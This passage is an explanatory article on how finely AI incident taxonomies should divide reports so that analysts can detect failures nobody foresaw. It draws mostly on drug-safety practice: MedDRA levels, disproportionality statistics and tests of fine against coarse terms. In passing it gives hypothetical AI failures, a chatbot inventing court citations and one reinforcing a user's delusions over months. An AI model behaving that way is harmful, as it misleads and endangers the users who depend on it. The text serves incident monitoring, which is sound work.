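# How coarse AI incident taxonomies should be to catch novel failure modes

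## What is an incident taxonomy, and what makes a failure novel?

An incident taxonomy is a set of categories, often arranged in levels, for sorting reports of harm or near harm. Drug regulators, hospitals and aviation authorities have used incident taxonomies for decades. More recently, several groups have built them for artificial intelligence, where a report might describe a wrongful arrest after a false face match or dangerous medical advice from a chatbot. The categories help investigators find earlier cases that resemble a new one and count the incidents of each kind.

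Counting reports matters most for failures that nobody foresaw, because one strange report proves little but forty similar ones in a month deserve an investigation. The taxonomy's granularity, or how finely it divides events, partly determines whether anyone notices the forty. Very narrow categories may spread them over a dozen headings, so that no heading looks unusual. A very broad category may already receive thousands of reports a month, so that forty more make no visible difference. Drug-safety researchers have faced this choice for decades and have measured some of its effects, so most of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from their field.

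### From a report to a code

Most drug-safety databases rely on spontaneous reports, in which a doctor, patient or manufacturer tells the regulator, outside any study, that they suspect a medicine caused harm. Nobody has to prove the link, and many people who could report never do, so the number of reports is a poor guide to how often the harm occurs.

AI incident reports are less standardised still. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes public databases that draw on news coverage and public submissions. Their inclusion criteria differ. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near misses, whereas the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, defines an incident by harm that has actually occurred. It is also unclear where one incident ends, so a database could record a fault that recurs across many deployments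 of one model as one incident or hundreds, which is a problem for any method that counts incidents.

People report incidents in ordinary words, and a coder then picks the closest term from a fixed list. In drug regulation, that list is usually MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities. For a bruised cheek, a coder can choose "Bruising of face", which automatically places the report under the broader term "Contusion" and every heading above it. According to ICH's *Introductory Guide MedDRA Version 27.1* (2024), the designers fixed these links in advance, so data-entry staff do not invent their own groupings.

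An expert can read every report in a small database, but not in one the size of the UK's Yellow Card scheme. *An interpretable machine learning framework for adverse drug reaction prediction* used data obtained from the scheme in January 2025, when it held 3,097,997 records. For databases too large to read report by report, the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) recommends summary statistics that draw attention to particular groups of reports. People still read the reports, and the statistics help them choose where to start. Calculating these statistics requires categories in which to count the reports.

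### MedDRA's five levels

MedDRA belongs to the ICH, the international council through which drug regulators and companies agree on common standards. It was first released in March 1999 (O'Hare, Ibrahim and Revelle, 2025, *The role of MedDRA in global pharmacovigilance and public health during COVID-19*), and regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States then adopted it. It was developed partly because older terminologies were too coarse. The faults the ICH lists include too few specific terms for data entry and too few levels for retrieval.

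*Ontological and Non-Ontological Resources for Associating Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities Terms* (Bousquet, Souvignet and colleagues, 2019) uses hepatitis B to show how the hierarchy works. The table follows hepatitis B from the bottom level to the top, with term counts from ICH's *What's New MedDRA Version 25.1* (2022).

| Level | Where hepatitis B belongs | Number of terms, September 2022 |
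|---|---|---|
| Lowest level term | Hepatitis B | 85,668 |
| Preferred term | Hepatitis B | 25,592 |
| High level term | Hepatic viral infections | 1,737 |
| High level group term | Hepatic and hepatobiliary disorders | 337 |
| System organ class | Hepatobiliary disorders | 27 |

The lowest level holds the wordings used in reports, such as "Joint inflammation" for arthritis, along with details like which part of the body was bruised. Every preferred term also appears there under its own name, which is why hepatitis B fills two rows. A preferred term stands for one medical concept. The levels above it exist for retrieval and display and are much coarser. An average high level term covers about 15 preferred terms, and an average organ class covers nearly 950.

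New terms appear mostly at the lower levels of the hierarchy, while the top levels hardly change. *Adverse events affecting recovery from seasonal influenza vaccination in the hypertensive population* reports 26,180 preferred terms and 87,592 lowest level terms in version 26.1. Version 29.0, from March 2026, added one high level term and no high level group terms or organ classes, according to the newsletter RegIntelHub.

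Hepatitis B is a liver disease and an infection, and MedDRA can classify it as both because one preferred term can belong to several organ classes. ICH calls this property multi-axiality. Each preferred term has one primary class so that grand totals don't count a report's term twice. For infections, the primary class is "Infections and infestations", so the liver class is secondary for hepatitis B.

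In version 25.1, the hepatobiliary class had 222 preferred terms with a primary link and 473 with a primary or secondary link. An analyst who counts only by primary class leaves out more than half of the class's terms, including hepatitis B. ICH made this exception to group all infections together in routine outputs, so that new problems among them would be easier to identify. It helps searches for infections but makes searches for liver damage somewhat harder.

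ICH states that it did not design MedDRA as a formal taxonomy and that terms at the same level are more specific in some organ classes than in others. The class for ear disorders has 102 primary preferred terms, while the class for laboratory tests and other investigations has 6,156.

### The recording level and the analysis level

Much of the disagreement over coarse and fine categories comes from treating the choice of recording level and the choice of analysis level as one decision. The recording level is the level of detail at which someone codes and stores a report. The analysis level is the level of detail at which someone later counts reports and tests the counts. The two levels can differ, as they often do in drug safety.

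The Yellow Card data have codes at all five MedDRA levels, but *An interpretable machine learning framework for adverse drug reaction prediction* analysed them by organ class, out of concern that under-reporting and inconsistent data would skew the results at finer levels. The US vaccine database supplies preferred terms. *Adverse events affecting recovery from seasonal influenza vaccination in the hypertensive population* converted these to high level terms, arguing that preferred terms split events into too many fragments. Both studies discarded detail only in their own calculations, so another group could still analyse the same databases at a finer level.

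Combining fine codes into coarse ones is easy, but splitting a coarse code is much harder because it requires returning to the original text, which may not have been kept. The complaint that narrow categories contain too few reports for statistics is therefore compatible with the complaint that broad categories lose information. The first is about the categories used for analysis, and the second is mostly about those used for recording. Fine recording also has drawbacks, since coders must choose among more terms and may choose differently.

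Drug safety analysts usually group events by preferred term. The European Medicines Agency calls this level a good choice, based on comparative testing. Australia's regulator also describes events by preferred term in its public database, according to TGA's *Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities*.

Its weakness is that several preferred terms can describe one medical problem. Bousquet and colleagues give the example of a drug that causes acute renal failure. Some health professionals will report that diagnosis and others "renal impairment", "blood creatinine abnormal" or "dialysis", so a test on the diagnosis alone may find nothing. *Newsletter 54* (2026) from CIOMS, an international body that publishes guidance on drug safety, describes the same difficulty in product labels, where terms relevant to one reaction can lie in different areas of MedDRA.

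Moving up a level or two often does not solve this. Laboratory results belong only to the "Investigations" class, so diabetes and raised blood glucose stay apart even at the top of the hierarchy, where there are just 27 headings. A coarser level merges terms according to the designers' categories, and a given drug reaction may span several of them.

For that reason, analysts also build groupings by hand, which are sets of preferred terms that they count together whether or not the hierarchy puts them side by side. ICH publishes Standardised MedDRA Queries, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its own set, which *Automated Generation of Custom MedDRA Queries Using SafeTerm Medical Map* (2025) uses as a benchmark for software that drafts such lists. After the researchers removed invalid entries, the FDA's query for palpitations contained one preferred term, compared with 21 for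 hypoglycaemia and 1,434 for malignancy.

### Observed against expected

A signal is a pattern in reports that suggests a possible new problem and calls for investigation. The standard statistical way to look for one is disproportionality analysis, which compares how often an event appears with a product against how often it would appear if the two were unrelated.

Suppose a database holds 100,000 reports, of which 1,000 concern a drug called D. The figures are invented.

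| | Hepatitis | Other events only | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug D | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 495 | 98,505 | 99,000 |

Among the other drugs, 495 of 99,000 reports mention hepatitis, or 0.5%. If D were no different, its 1,000 reports would include about 5 with hepatitis. They include 20, so the observed-to-expected ratio is 20 / 5 = 4. In general, with *a* and *b* for the two cells in D's row and *c* and *d* for the two below:

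observed / expected = *a* / [(*a* + *b*) × *c* / (*c* + *d*)]

Some methods calculate the expected share from the whole database, including D. Here that gives 1,000 × 515 / 100,000 = 5.15 expected reports and a ratio of 3.9. The difference matters only when one product accounts for a large part of all reports of an event.

A ratio of 4 does not mean that D quadruples the risk of hepatitis, because the table doesn't count the people who took D, and a newspaper story about D could by itself bring in more reports. The ratio also doesn't show how much data it is based on. A drug with 50 reports, one of them hepatitis, has a ratio of 4 as well. Analysts therefore often apply their threshold to the lower end of a confidence interval, which falls further below the ratio when there are few reports. The lower end of a 95% interval is about 2.6 for D and about 0.6 for the other drug, so a threshold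 of 1 flags only D.

The analysis level determines the first column's heading. Changing the heading from "hepatitis" to "hepatobiliary disorders" changes the observed count, the expected count and possibly the conclusion, even without any new reports.

Researchers need a reference set to judge a method, which is a list of known problems and the dates they came to light. Sensitivity is the share of real problems that the method flags. Positive predictive value is the share of its flags that are real problems. If a reference set lists 50 problems, and a method raises 200 flags of which 30 match the list, sensitivity is 60% and positive predictive value is 15%. The European Medicines Agency adds speed as a third measure, since a correct flag that arrives years late protects few people. It also cautions that these figures depend on the reference set and change as reports accumulate, so they are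 most useful for comparing methods on the same database at the same time.

### Three ways to be new

A novel failure mode is a kind of failure that the taxonomy's designers did not anticipate. People also use "novel" more loosely for three situations, which require quite different things of the categories.

Sometimes a familiar kind of event appears with a new product. Heart attacks had a code long before doctors connected them with rofecoxib, the painkiller that Merck withdrew in 2004. Similarly, a newly released chatbot may invent court citations just as older ones did. In both cases, only the pairing of event and product is new. The category already exists, coders know how to use it, and the two-by-two table is designed for this case. Routine signal detection in drug safety is largely a search for new pairings, so its results may not carry over to other purposes.

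In other cases the event is new and reports of it are spread across several existing categories. Some people who received adenovirus-based COVID-19 vaccines developed blood clots together with a low platelet count, and MedDRA had separate terms for the two conditions, in different organ classes. Similarly, reports of a chatbot that reinforces a user's delusions over several months might be coded as false information, self-harm or emotional dependence. Each code is reasonable, but no single category's count shows the pattern. Analysts could find it by grouping those particular terms, but only if they think to do so. For the vaccine cases, they had a ready-made query for clotting events, as O'Hare and colleagues describe.

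Other events fit no existing category. MedDRA's release of 1 March 2020 had no terms for COVID-19, and its maintainers added 68 in a special update on 19 April. Sidhu and colleagues point out that an AI incident taxonomy based on methods or technologies and created before the transformer (the neural-network design behind today's language models) would now put most incidents under "other".

The seven-week repair of MedDRA was impressive, but it was easier because doctors had already identified the disease and everyone knew which terms were missing. Nobody can request a category for a failure that has no name yet.

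In practice, whether an event looks scattered across categories or without a category depends on the coders. When an event fits no category, one coder picks "other" and another picks the nearest existing term. If most coders pick the nearest term, a gap in the taxonomy looks like a slight rise in several ordinary categories.

### The open problem

At a workshop in Seoul in July 2026, Sidhu and colleagues listed granularity as an unsolved problem. They ask whether incident taxonomies can be mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive "without becoming too coarse to be informative". Categories are mutually exclusive if no incident belongs in two of them, which prevents double counting, and collectively exhaustive if every incident belongs in at least one.

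A taxonomy's categories are easy to make exhaustive or mutually exclusive. A taxonomy whose only category is "harm" meets both conditions but is useless. Adding "other" to any list makes it nominally exhaustive, but groups the incidents that the designers failed to foresee under a heading that describes none of them. The difficulty is meeting both conditions with categories narrow enough that an investigator can learn something from the number of incidents in one.

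MedDRA lets a term belong to several classes but names one of them as primary, so that totals count the term only once. Storing narrow codes helps further, because a database can then group them into broad totals that still sum correctly. AI databases have less room to do this, since one of the better-known schemes, from the MIT AI Risk Repository, stops at 24 subdomains, and analysis can't recover a distinction that nobody recorded.

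Sidhu and colleagues also ask how categories can keep their meaning as the technology changes, without constant revisions that prevent comparing one year's counts with the next. MedDRA's maintainers revise it twice a year and accept some loss of comparability. When a lowest level term becomes outdated, they mark it as non-current instead of deleting it, so that analysts can still retrieve the old reports that use it.

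## Why does the level of detail change what can be detected?

The number of reports in a category varies from month to month even when nothing has changed. A category that averages 100 reports a month might receive 92 one month and 109 the next, so an analyst has to judge any rise against this ordinary variation. If reports arrive independently, the count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) is the square root of its average. An average of 100 gives a standard deviation of 10, and an average of 4 gives 2. Large categories therefore vary more in absolute terms but less in proportion to their size.

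### When the broad category shows more

Suppose a broad category contains *m* narrow ones, each with *E* background reports in an average month. A new failure adds *s* reports, spread evenly over *k* of the narrow categories. Each of those *k* categories gains *s*/*k* reports, and its standard deviation is √*E*. The broad category gains all *s* reports, but its background is *mE*. Measured in standard deviations, the two rises are:

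one affected narrow category: (*s*/*k*) / √*E*

the broad category: *s* / √(*mE*)

Dividing the second expression by the first gives *k*/√*m*, which doesn't depend on the size of the failure or the background. The broad category therefore shows the failure more clearly when *k* is greater than √*m*. For example, merging 25 narrow categories makes the signal *k* times larger but the noise only 5 times larger, because independent fluctuations partly cancel, so merging helps if the failure touches more than 5 of the 25. The same arithmetic applies to the reports for a single drug, with *E* as the expected count from the two-by-two table.

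Pooling two similar, independent categories increases random variation by a factor of √2, or about 1.4, so it should help detect a problem that affects both and make a problem that affects only one harder to detect. Reis and Mandl (2003), in *Integrating syndromic surveillance data across multiple locations*, found this pattern when they added simulated outbreaks to the visit records of two hospitals. Pooled data were more sensitive to outbreaks divided evenly between the hospitals, and separate data were better for outbreaks at only one.

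The rule gives a crossing point just under 4 for an average MedDRA high level term, which has about 15 preferred terms, and about 31 for an average organ class, which has nearly 950. These figures are rough because real preferred terms have very unequal backgrounds, but few drug reactions would naturally spread over 31 terms. WHO-ART, an older terminology, offered even fewer group sizes between the extremes. Alecu, Bousquet and Jaulent (2008), in *A case report*, calculated that its high level terms averaged 4 terms each and its organ classes 58, and complained that analysts could form only very small or very large groups.

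### A concentrated failure and a scattered one

Suppose a database has 20 broad categories, each divided into 25 narrow ones, and each narrow category averages 4 background reports a month. An analyst can run 20 tests, one per broad category, or 500, one per narrow category.

Running more tests produces more false alarms. If each test had a 5% false-alarm rate, an uneventful month would produce about one false alarm at the broad level and 25 at the narrow level. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a month near 5%, each broad test can have a false-alarm rate of 0.25%, which requires a threshold of 2.81 standard deviations, while each narrow test can have a rate of only 0.01%, which requires a threshold of 3.72.

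Two hypothetical failures each add reports to narrow categories within the same broad category. The first adds 10 reports to each of 2 narrow categories, for a total of 20. The second adds 2 reports to each of 18, for a total of 36.

| Level | Bar, in standard deviations | 20 extra reports in 2 categories | 36 extra reports over 18 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow (500 tests) | 3.72 | 10 / 2 = 5.0, caught | 2 / 2 = 1.0, missed |
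| Broad (20 tests) | 2.81 | 20 / 10 = 2.0, missed | 36 / 10 = 3.6, caught |

An analyst who looks only at narrow categories will catch the concentrated failure but has almost no chance of noticing the scattered one, even though the scattered one produces almost twice as many reports. An analyst who looks only at broad categories will catch the scattered failure and miss the concentrated one.

The table describes an average month and relies on the normal distribution, which fits counts near 100 well but counts near 4 badly. A narrow category would pass the threshold of 3.72 standard deviations with 12 reports, but a Poisson count that averages 4 reaches 12 about nine times as often as the correction allows. The exact threshold is 14 reports for a narrow category and 130 for a broad one. At those thresholds, the narrow tests catch the concentrated failure in about 81% of months and the scattered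 one in 2%. The broad tests catch the concentrated failure in 17% of months and the scattered one in 74%.

The correction also means that the broad level starts to do better when a failure touches fewer categories, because the broad category has a less strict threshold. With the exact thresholds, a failure must add 10 reports to one narrow category or 30 to the broad one, so the broad level does better once the failure touches more than about 3 categories, rather than 5.

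### What extra tests cost

The threshold for statistical significance rises slowly as the number of tests grows. For one drug, it is about 2.9 standard deviations when testing MedDRA's 27 organ classes and about 4.6 when testing all 25,592 preferred terms. Nearly a thousand times as many tests raise the threshold by only about 60%, so the number of tests alone is a weak argument against narrow categories. It matters most for failures whose signals are already close to the threshold.

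Workload may matter more than the statistics. *Tradeoffs Driving Policy and Research Decisions in Biosurveillance* (Burkom, Loschen and colleagues, 2008) describes systems that watch for disease outbreaks by counting clinic visits for groups of symptoms. A US state health department might follow 6 to 12 such groups in dozens of hospitals, along with pharmacy sales and calls to nurse hotlines. Burkom and colleagues warn that the alerts can overwhelm a department where one or two people monitor them alongside other jobs.

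Drug-safety analysts often use fixed thresholds that don't depend on the number of tests. *Evaluation of pitolisant, sodium oxybate, solriamfetol, and modafinil*, an analysis of US reports on narcolepsy drugs, uses a typical rule, which flags a drug-event pair if it has at least 3 reports, an observed-to-expected ratio of at least 2, and a chi-squared statistic of at least 4. The last condition corresponds to roughly 2 standard deviations, whether the analyst tests 20 pairs or 20,000. In *Should methods of correction for multiple comparisons be applied in pharmacovigilance?*, Scotti, Romio and colleagues (2015) describe the large number of associations investigated at once as a common limitation of drug-safety databases.

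### When categories rise together

The √*m* rule assumes that narrow categories fluctuate independently. News coverage or an easier reporting form can raise all of them at once, and then the fluctuations no longer cancel out. In the example, a 10% rise across all categories adds 0.4 reports to a narrow category, or a fifth of a standard deviation, and 10 reports to the broad category, or one standard deviation. In a category that averages 10,000 reports, the same rise would add 1,000 reports, or 10 standard deviations, and set off a false alarm.

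Burkom and colleagues note that in broad symptom groups, the arrival of a new clinic or a fault in data transmission can look like an outbreak. Broad categories therefore need a good model of the background. Such a model is easier to build for broad groups because their counts show seasonal and weekly cycles clearly enough for an analyst to model and subtract them, whereas counts in narrow groups are often too sparse for that.

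### Ratios and dilution

So far the comparison has been in standard deviations. Many drug-safety rules also use a ratio of observed to expected reports, and ratios work against broad categories:

one affected narrow category: 1 + *s* / (*kE*)

the broad category: 1 + *s* / (*mE*)

Since *k* can't exceed *m*, the broad category's ratio can never be the higher of the two. The ratios are equal only when the failure affects every narrow category. Otherwise, background reports from the unaffected categories lower the broad category's ratio.

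In the example, the concentrated failure has a ratio of 3.5 in its narrow categories and 1.2 in the broad one. The scattered failure has a ratio of 1.5 in its narrow categories and 1.36 in the broad one. A rule that requires a ratio of 2 would miss the scattered failure at both levels, even though the broad count is 3.6 standard deviations above its average. To reach a ratio of 2, the broad category would need 100 reports above its average, which is 10 standard deviations.

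A threshold on the lower end of a confidence interval is fairer to broad categories because they contain more reports. For 136 reports against an expected 100, the lower end of the 95% interval for the ratio is about 1.15, so a threshold of 1 flags the scattered failure. The European Medicines Agency reports that this kind of threshold performed better without an added minimum ratio. It also warns that a threshold above 1 could hide modest increases in the risk of a reaction. An organisation that wants to test broad categories should probably avoid a minimum ratio.

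### Nearly empty categories

Narrow categories have a further advantage when they normally receive almost no reports. Suppose a category averages one report every hundred months. Three reports in one month would occur by chance about once in six million months, which is rare enough to remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for testing every preferred term in MedDRA. In a category that averages 100 reports a month, the same three reports would be indistinguishable from normal monthly variation.

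But a single report in that category gives a ratio of 100. If the database has 500 such categories, about five will show this ratio each month by chance. *Challenges and Opportunities of Real-World Data*, the analysis plan for a drug-safety study called Optimise:MS, describes simple ratios as very unstable when events are rare. Its remedy is shrinkage, a statistical adjustment that pulls a ratio towards 1 when it is based on few reports.

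A cruder remedy is to ignore categories with fewer than a set number of reports. *Choosing thresholds for statistical signal detection with the proportional reporting ratio* tested such minimums on EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected drug reactions, against a list of known reactions. Raising the minimum from 3 reports to 5 removed 25% of the false positives but lost 12% of the true signals detected early. Raising the threshold for the ratio's lower confidence limit also reduced false positives, but with important losses of sensitivity. The study recommends the higher minimum, at first only for products whose safety is already well understood. That caution seems right, since losing 12% of early signals would matter most for new products.

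Minimum counts are most likely to exclude failures whose reports are scattered across many categories. If 36 reports fall in 18 otherwise empty categories, 2 in each, a minimum of 3 per category excludes all of them from analysis, however unlikely 2 reports in any one of those categories may be.

### Evidence from maps

Epidemiologists face a similar choice when they decide how large the areas on a map should be in a search for disease clusters. In *Effect of spatial resolution on cluster detection*, Ozonoff, Jeffery and colleagues (2007) simulated 3,000 sets of case locations and analysed them at 12 levels of coarseness. The chance of detecting a cluster fell from nearly 100% with exact locations to roughly 40% at the coarsest level. *Detecting cancer clusters in a regional population with local cluster tests*, another simulation study, also favours smaller areas, because the greater precision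 of large areas did not make up for the dilution of small high-risk ones.

A third simulation, in *Influence of Spatial Resolution on Space-Time Disease Cluster Detection*, found almost no loss. It used records of viral lung infections in Tennessee. Replacing exact locations with ZIP codes reduced the chance of detection by only about 1.4% on average, and replacing them with counties reduced it by about 2.0%. The sizes of the clusters probably explain much of the difference from the earlier simulations. An average county in the study covered about 710 square kilometres, the area of a circle with a radius of 15 km, and many of the artificial clusters were larger than that. For the smallest clusters, the chance of detection never exceeded 26% at any resolution, so it had little room to fall.

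These results support storing fine detail, but they don't show that an analyst should count each small area separately. Ozonoff and colleagues used a scan statistic, which tries many possible cluster positions and sizes and picks out the most unusual, so exact locations let it search large groups as well as small ones.

### Sparse and dense signals

Statisticians have studied a general version of this problem. They call a signal sparse if it affects few of the things tested and dense if it affects many. In *Global testing under sparse alternatives*, Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2010) ask when it is possible to tell whether any of *p* effects are real.

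They compare two tests. Analysis of variance, or ANOVA, adds up the squares of all measured effects, so many small ones can together produce a large total. The Max test looks only at the largest effect and corrects for the number of candidates, *p*. They prove that ANOVA is essentially optimal if about √*p* or more of the effects are real, meaning that no other test could detect much weaker signals. The Max test is optimal if fewer than about the fourth root of *p* are real. With 10,000 candidates, these boundaries are around 100 and 10 real effects.

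The wrong test can miss an effect that another test would detect. To detect a single real effect among 10,000, ANOVA needs the effect to be around 10 standard deviations, whereas the Max test needs a little over 4.

Between the two boundaries, a method called higher criticism is optimal, while neither test is. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, developed it from an idea of the statistician John Tukey. It tests whether more categories are moderately high than chance would produce, even if none is extreme. In the scattered example, chance alone would put about 2.8 of the 25 narrow categories at 7 reports or more. The failure raises that to about 7.5, an excess of 3 standard deviations, although no single category looks remarkable. Higher criticism makes this comparison at many cut-offs and uses the largest excess, measured in standard deviations.

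The proofs assume that the noise is normal, that most of the explanatory variables are only weakly correlated, and that the real effects have random positions and signs. Incident counts don't fully meet these assumptions. The results also describe the limit as *p* grows towards infinity, so they indicate how the boundaries scale but not exactly where they lie for 25 categories.

*The Sparse Poisson Means Model* (Arias-Castro and Wang, 2015) studies a setting closer to incident reports, with independent Poisson counts and known averages, and includes a version in which the counts can only rise. It shows that for dense signals, adding up every category's excess in standard deviations is optimal. If all the backgrounds are equal, that sum is √*m* times the broad category's excess, also in standard deviations, so testing the broad total is optimal. For very sparse signals, testing each category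 separately with a Bonferroni correction is optimal, as in the normal case.

The match with the normal case requires average counts well above the natural logarithm of the number of categories. For 500 categories that logarithm is about 6.2, so an average of 4 is too low. Arias-Castro and Wang prove that when averages are well below the logarithm and the signal affects fewer than about the square root of the number of categories, separate tests with a Bonferroni correction are sufficient and higher criticism is unnecessary. Their theory assumes an average of at least one report per category, so it does not cover nearly empty categories, where a few reports can be decisive. Small counts could be common in AI monitoring, depending on how many incidents are available.

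Detecting a signal is also easier than locating it. ANOVA can detect that some effects are real without identifying which ones. Arias-Castro and colleagues show that when a signal is too weak for the Max test but strong enough for higher criticism, the largest measured effect usually belongs to a candidate with no real effect. An investigator who responded to such an alarm by reading the reports in the most elevated category would probably be reading the wrong ones.

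### Why there is no single best level

The best level of detail depends on *k*, the number of narrow categories that the failure touches, and nobody knows *k* in advance for an unanticipated failure. *Drug safety data mining with a tree-based scan statistic* (2013) points out that even for drugs, nobody knows beforehand whether a product will damage the mitral valve, all heart valves or the heart more generally. The number of categories also depends on how consistently coders describe the failure.

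An analyst can test both levels, as Reis and Mandl recommend for hospital data. For unknown sparsity, Arias-Castro and colleagues similarly suggest running ANOVA and higher criticism together, with a simple correction for using two tests. Splitting the false-alarm allowance makes each test moderately less sensitive. If the analyst in the worked example divides the 5% allowance equally between the levels, the thresholds rise to 15 reports for a narrow category and 133 for a broad one. The narrow tests then catch the concentrated failure in about 60% of months instead of 81%, and the broad tests catch the scattered one in 63% instead of 74%. Tree-based scan statistics extend this approach to every level of a hierarchy.

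Testing every level still doesn't help if the failure is spread across several broad categories. Suppose the 18 affected categories belong to three broad ones, 6 in each. Each broad category then gains 12 reports, or 1.2 standard deviations, and tests at both levels miss the failure. A grouping of exactly those 18 categories would show an excess of 4.2 standard deviations, compared with 3.6 when all 18 fell within one broad category. However, there are more than 10³² ways to choose 18 categories from 500, and a Bonferroni correction for all of them would raise the detection threshold to about 12 standard deviations. The analyst needs some other reason to try that grouping, such as medical knowledge or similar wording in the reports.

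## What did drug-safety studies find when they compared fine and coarse terms?

By 2004, a few years after MedDRA's release, some drug-safety specialists were warning that its preferred terms were too narrow for analysis, so anyone counting by them could underestimate a risk. They also considered the middle levels of the hierarchy too inconsistent to count by, and wanted MedDRA's maintainers to redesign them. In the meantime, they expected companies to invent their own groupings, which would undo some of the benefit of a shared dictionary.

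These arguments were about how the dictionary was built. To measure how much the level of the terms matters in practice, researchers had to apply the same statistics to the same reports at several levels.

### Broader groupings gave a better list of flags

Pearson, Hauben and colleagues (2009), in *Influence of the MedDRA registered hierarchy on pharmacovigilance data mining results*, made this comparison for 26 drugs, using FDA reports from 2001 through 2005. They grouped events by preferred term, by high level term and by Standardised MedDRA Query. They applied three statistical methods to each grouping, in case the answer depended on the method. The proportional reporting ratio is an observed-to-expected ratio like the one in the hepatitis example. The Gamma Poisson Shrinker adds shrinkage. The urn model treats the reports as random draws and measures how unlikely the observed count would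 be.

The researchers compared the flags with a reference database of documented reactions to the 26 drugs. They concentrated on "unlabeled supported" flags, which are close to what a safety monitor hopes to find. For these flags, the drug's US prescribing information did not describe the reaction at the time of approval, but some published evidence linked the reaction to the drug.

The share of flags in this class was lowest for preferred terms, higher for high level terms and highest for the standardised queries. All three statistical methods gave this order. The proportional reporting ratio gave a smaller share than the other two methods at every level, but there was no evidence that the advantage of broader groupings depended on the method.

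The share of supported flags can rise without the analyst finding more problems. Suppose a drug has 20 flags at the preferred-term level, 4 supported and 16 not. If the 4 supported terms belong to four different groupings and the other 16 belong to six more, switching to groupings leaves 10 flags. The supported share rises from 20% to 40%, but the supported flags come from the same four terms. A broad grouping may also match the reference database more easily, because it contains more terms that could correspond to a documented reaction.

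A shorter list is still useful to the person who has to read it. But Pearson and colleagues point out that groupings describe a problem in less specific medical language, and that an analyst must examine the preferred terms inside each flagged grouping to find out what caused the flag. Standardised MedDRA Queries contain about 50 to 200 terms each, according to *Patterns of use and impact of standardised MedDRA query analyses*, so this can take a while.

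### Groupings did not give earlier warnings

Even a good list of flags can come too late, so PROTECT, a European research project coordinated by the European Medicines Agency from 2009 to 2015, tested whether grouping terms would have revealed past problems sooner. Hill and colleagues presented the results in 2012. In this kind of test, researchers take signals that regulators have already recognised, go back through the earlier reports and note when each type of category would first have passed the threshold.

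Drug-safety studies found no overall benefit in searching by high level terms or standardised queries rather than by individual preferred terms, according to the Innovative Medicines Initiative's *IMI1 Final Project Report* (2017). Grouping terms that were closely related clinically saved some time, but the report calls the gain "relatively minor" and recommends further research on such groupings.

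The size of a grouping might matter so much because it affects how long an analyst waits for a signal. In an invented example, doctors use two preferred terms interchangeably for the same reaction. For one drug, each term would normally receive 0.1 reports a month, and the reaction adds 0.2 a month to each. The analyst uses the same rule as the narcolepsy study (at least 3 reports, a ratio of 2 and a chi-squared statistic of 4). The chi-squared values are approximate.

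| Terms counted together | Expected reports a month | Observed reports a month | Ratio | Months until chi-squared reaches 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the two terms | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 10 |
| Both terms | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 5 |
| Both terms and 13 unaffected ones | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.3 | About 38 |

Combining the two terms halves the wait. Adding 13 unaffected terms, which makes the grouping about as large as an average high level term, extends the wait to more than three years. But the analyst would never flag this larger grouping under this rule, because its ratio would stay near 1.3.

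More generally, if a reaction is spread evenly over *k* of the *m* terms in a grouping, and all the terms have the same background:

waiting time for the grouping / waiting time for one affected term = *m* / *k*²

By the same √*m* rule, a grouping of *m* terms gives an earlier warning only if *k*, the number of those terms the drug affects, is greater than √*m*. For standardised queries with 50 to 200 terms, the drug must affect more than about 7 to 14 terms. A pair of near-synonyms easily meets the condition. The formula leaves out the minimum number of reports, which favours groupings, and the minimum ratio, which works against them.

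The experiments described in *How to interact with medical terminologies?* had the same problem. Researchers grouped preferred terms with and without an ontology, a formal description of what each term means. Grouping could increase the number of signals but did not necessarily detect them earlier. The researchers suspected that their groups were too large and proposed trying smaller ones. Some later methods try to get the benefit of grouping without merging terms, by letting the estimate for one term draw on the estimates for similar terms.

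The results of Pearson and Hill are compatible because Pearson and colleagues measured what share of the flags were worth having, regardless of timing, while Hill and colleagues measured when the flags appeared. If a preferred term passes the threshold in 2002 and its grouping passes in 2004, both flags count equally in Pearson's kind of study, but the grouping is two years late in Hill's. An organisation with too many flags to read would care more about Pearson's result. For a new kind of harm that is still spreading, timing is probably more important.

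### What the European Medicines Agency recommends

The European Medicines Agency endorses preferred terms because of their sensitivity and positive predictive value. Its 2017 guidance adds that no formally defined grouping has proved better, which does not show that groupings are worse. The only study it cites for the endorsement is the two-page paper by Hill and colleagues, which is thin support for a rule that affects so much monitoring.

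The agency also limits the advice to routine screening. It accepts that other levels may suit targeted monitoring of a particular risk, and that analysts may combine preferred terms that are effectively synonyms. It recommends that each organisation test its system on its own database, because performance varies with the range of products covered.

PROTECT's other results suggest that the coarseness of the terms may not be the most important choice. Across databases belonging to companies, national regulators and international organisations, the threshold for a flag mattered much more than the choice of disproportionality statistic. The source of the data can matter more still. The Innovative Medicines Initiative describes a search of UK general practice records for about 500 historical signals. None appeared there before the European Medicines Agency first raised it, often because the records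 did not reliably capture the drug. Researchers did detect some of the known reactions in VigiBase, an international database of spontaneous reports, even when they used only UK reports.

PROTECT researchers also got better results when they analysed subgroups of reports separately, for example by the patient's age or country, than when they analysed all reports together. A reaction that mainly affects children is diluted when analysts pool children's reports with adults', just as a reaction in one preferred term is diluted within an organ class. The European Medicines Agency reports gains in both sensitivity and precision for large international databases, but warns that small databases may not benefit. Subgroups in a small database may contain too few reports.

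The European Medicines Agency's *PROTECT* (2016), a summary of the project's recommendations, also advises keeping a list of terms for events that are serious or very likely to be drug reactions, and using it systematically so that analysts don't miss these events. Such a list requires a database that records narrow terms.

### Counting by narrow terms and judging by broad ones

Staff at the European Medicines Agency have also tested an algorithm that uses different levels for different steps. *An algorithm to detect unexpected increases in frequency of reports* (Pinheiro, Candore and colleagues, 2017) describes its use on EudraVigilance. The algorithm looks for sudden increases in reports, which might come from a contaminated batch, a recurring medication error or the spread of drug abuse. Standard disproportionality statistics are slow to show such increases because analysts usually calculate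 them from all reports to date.

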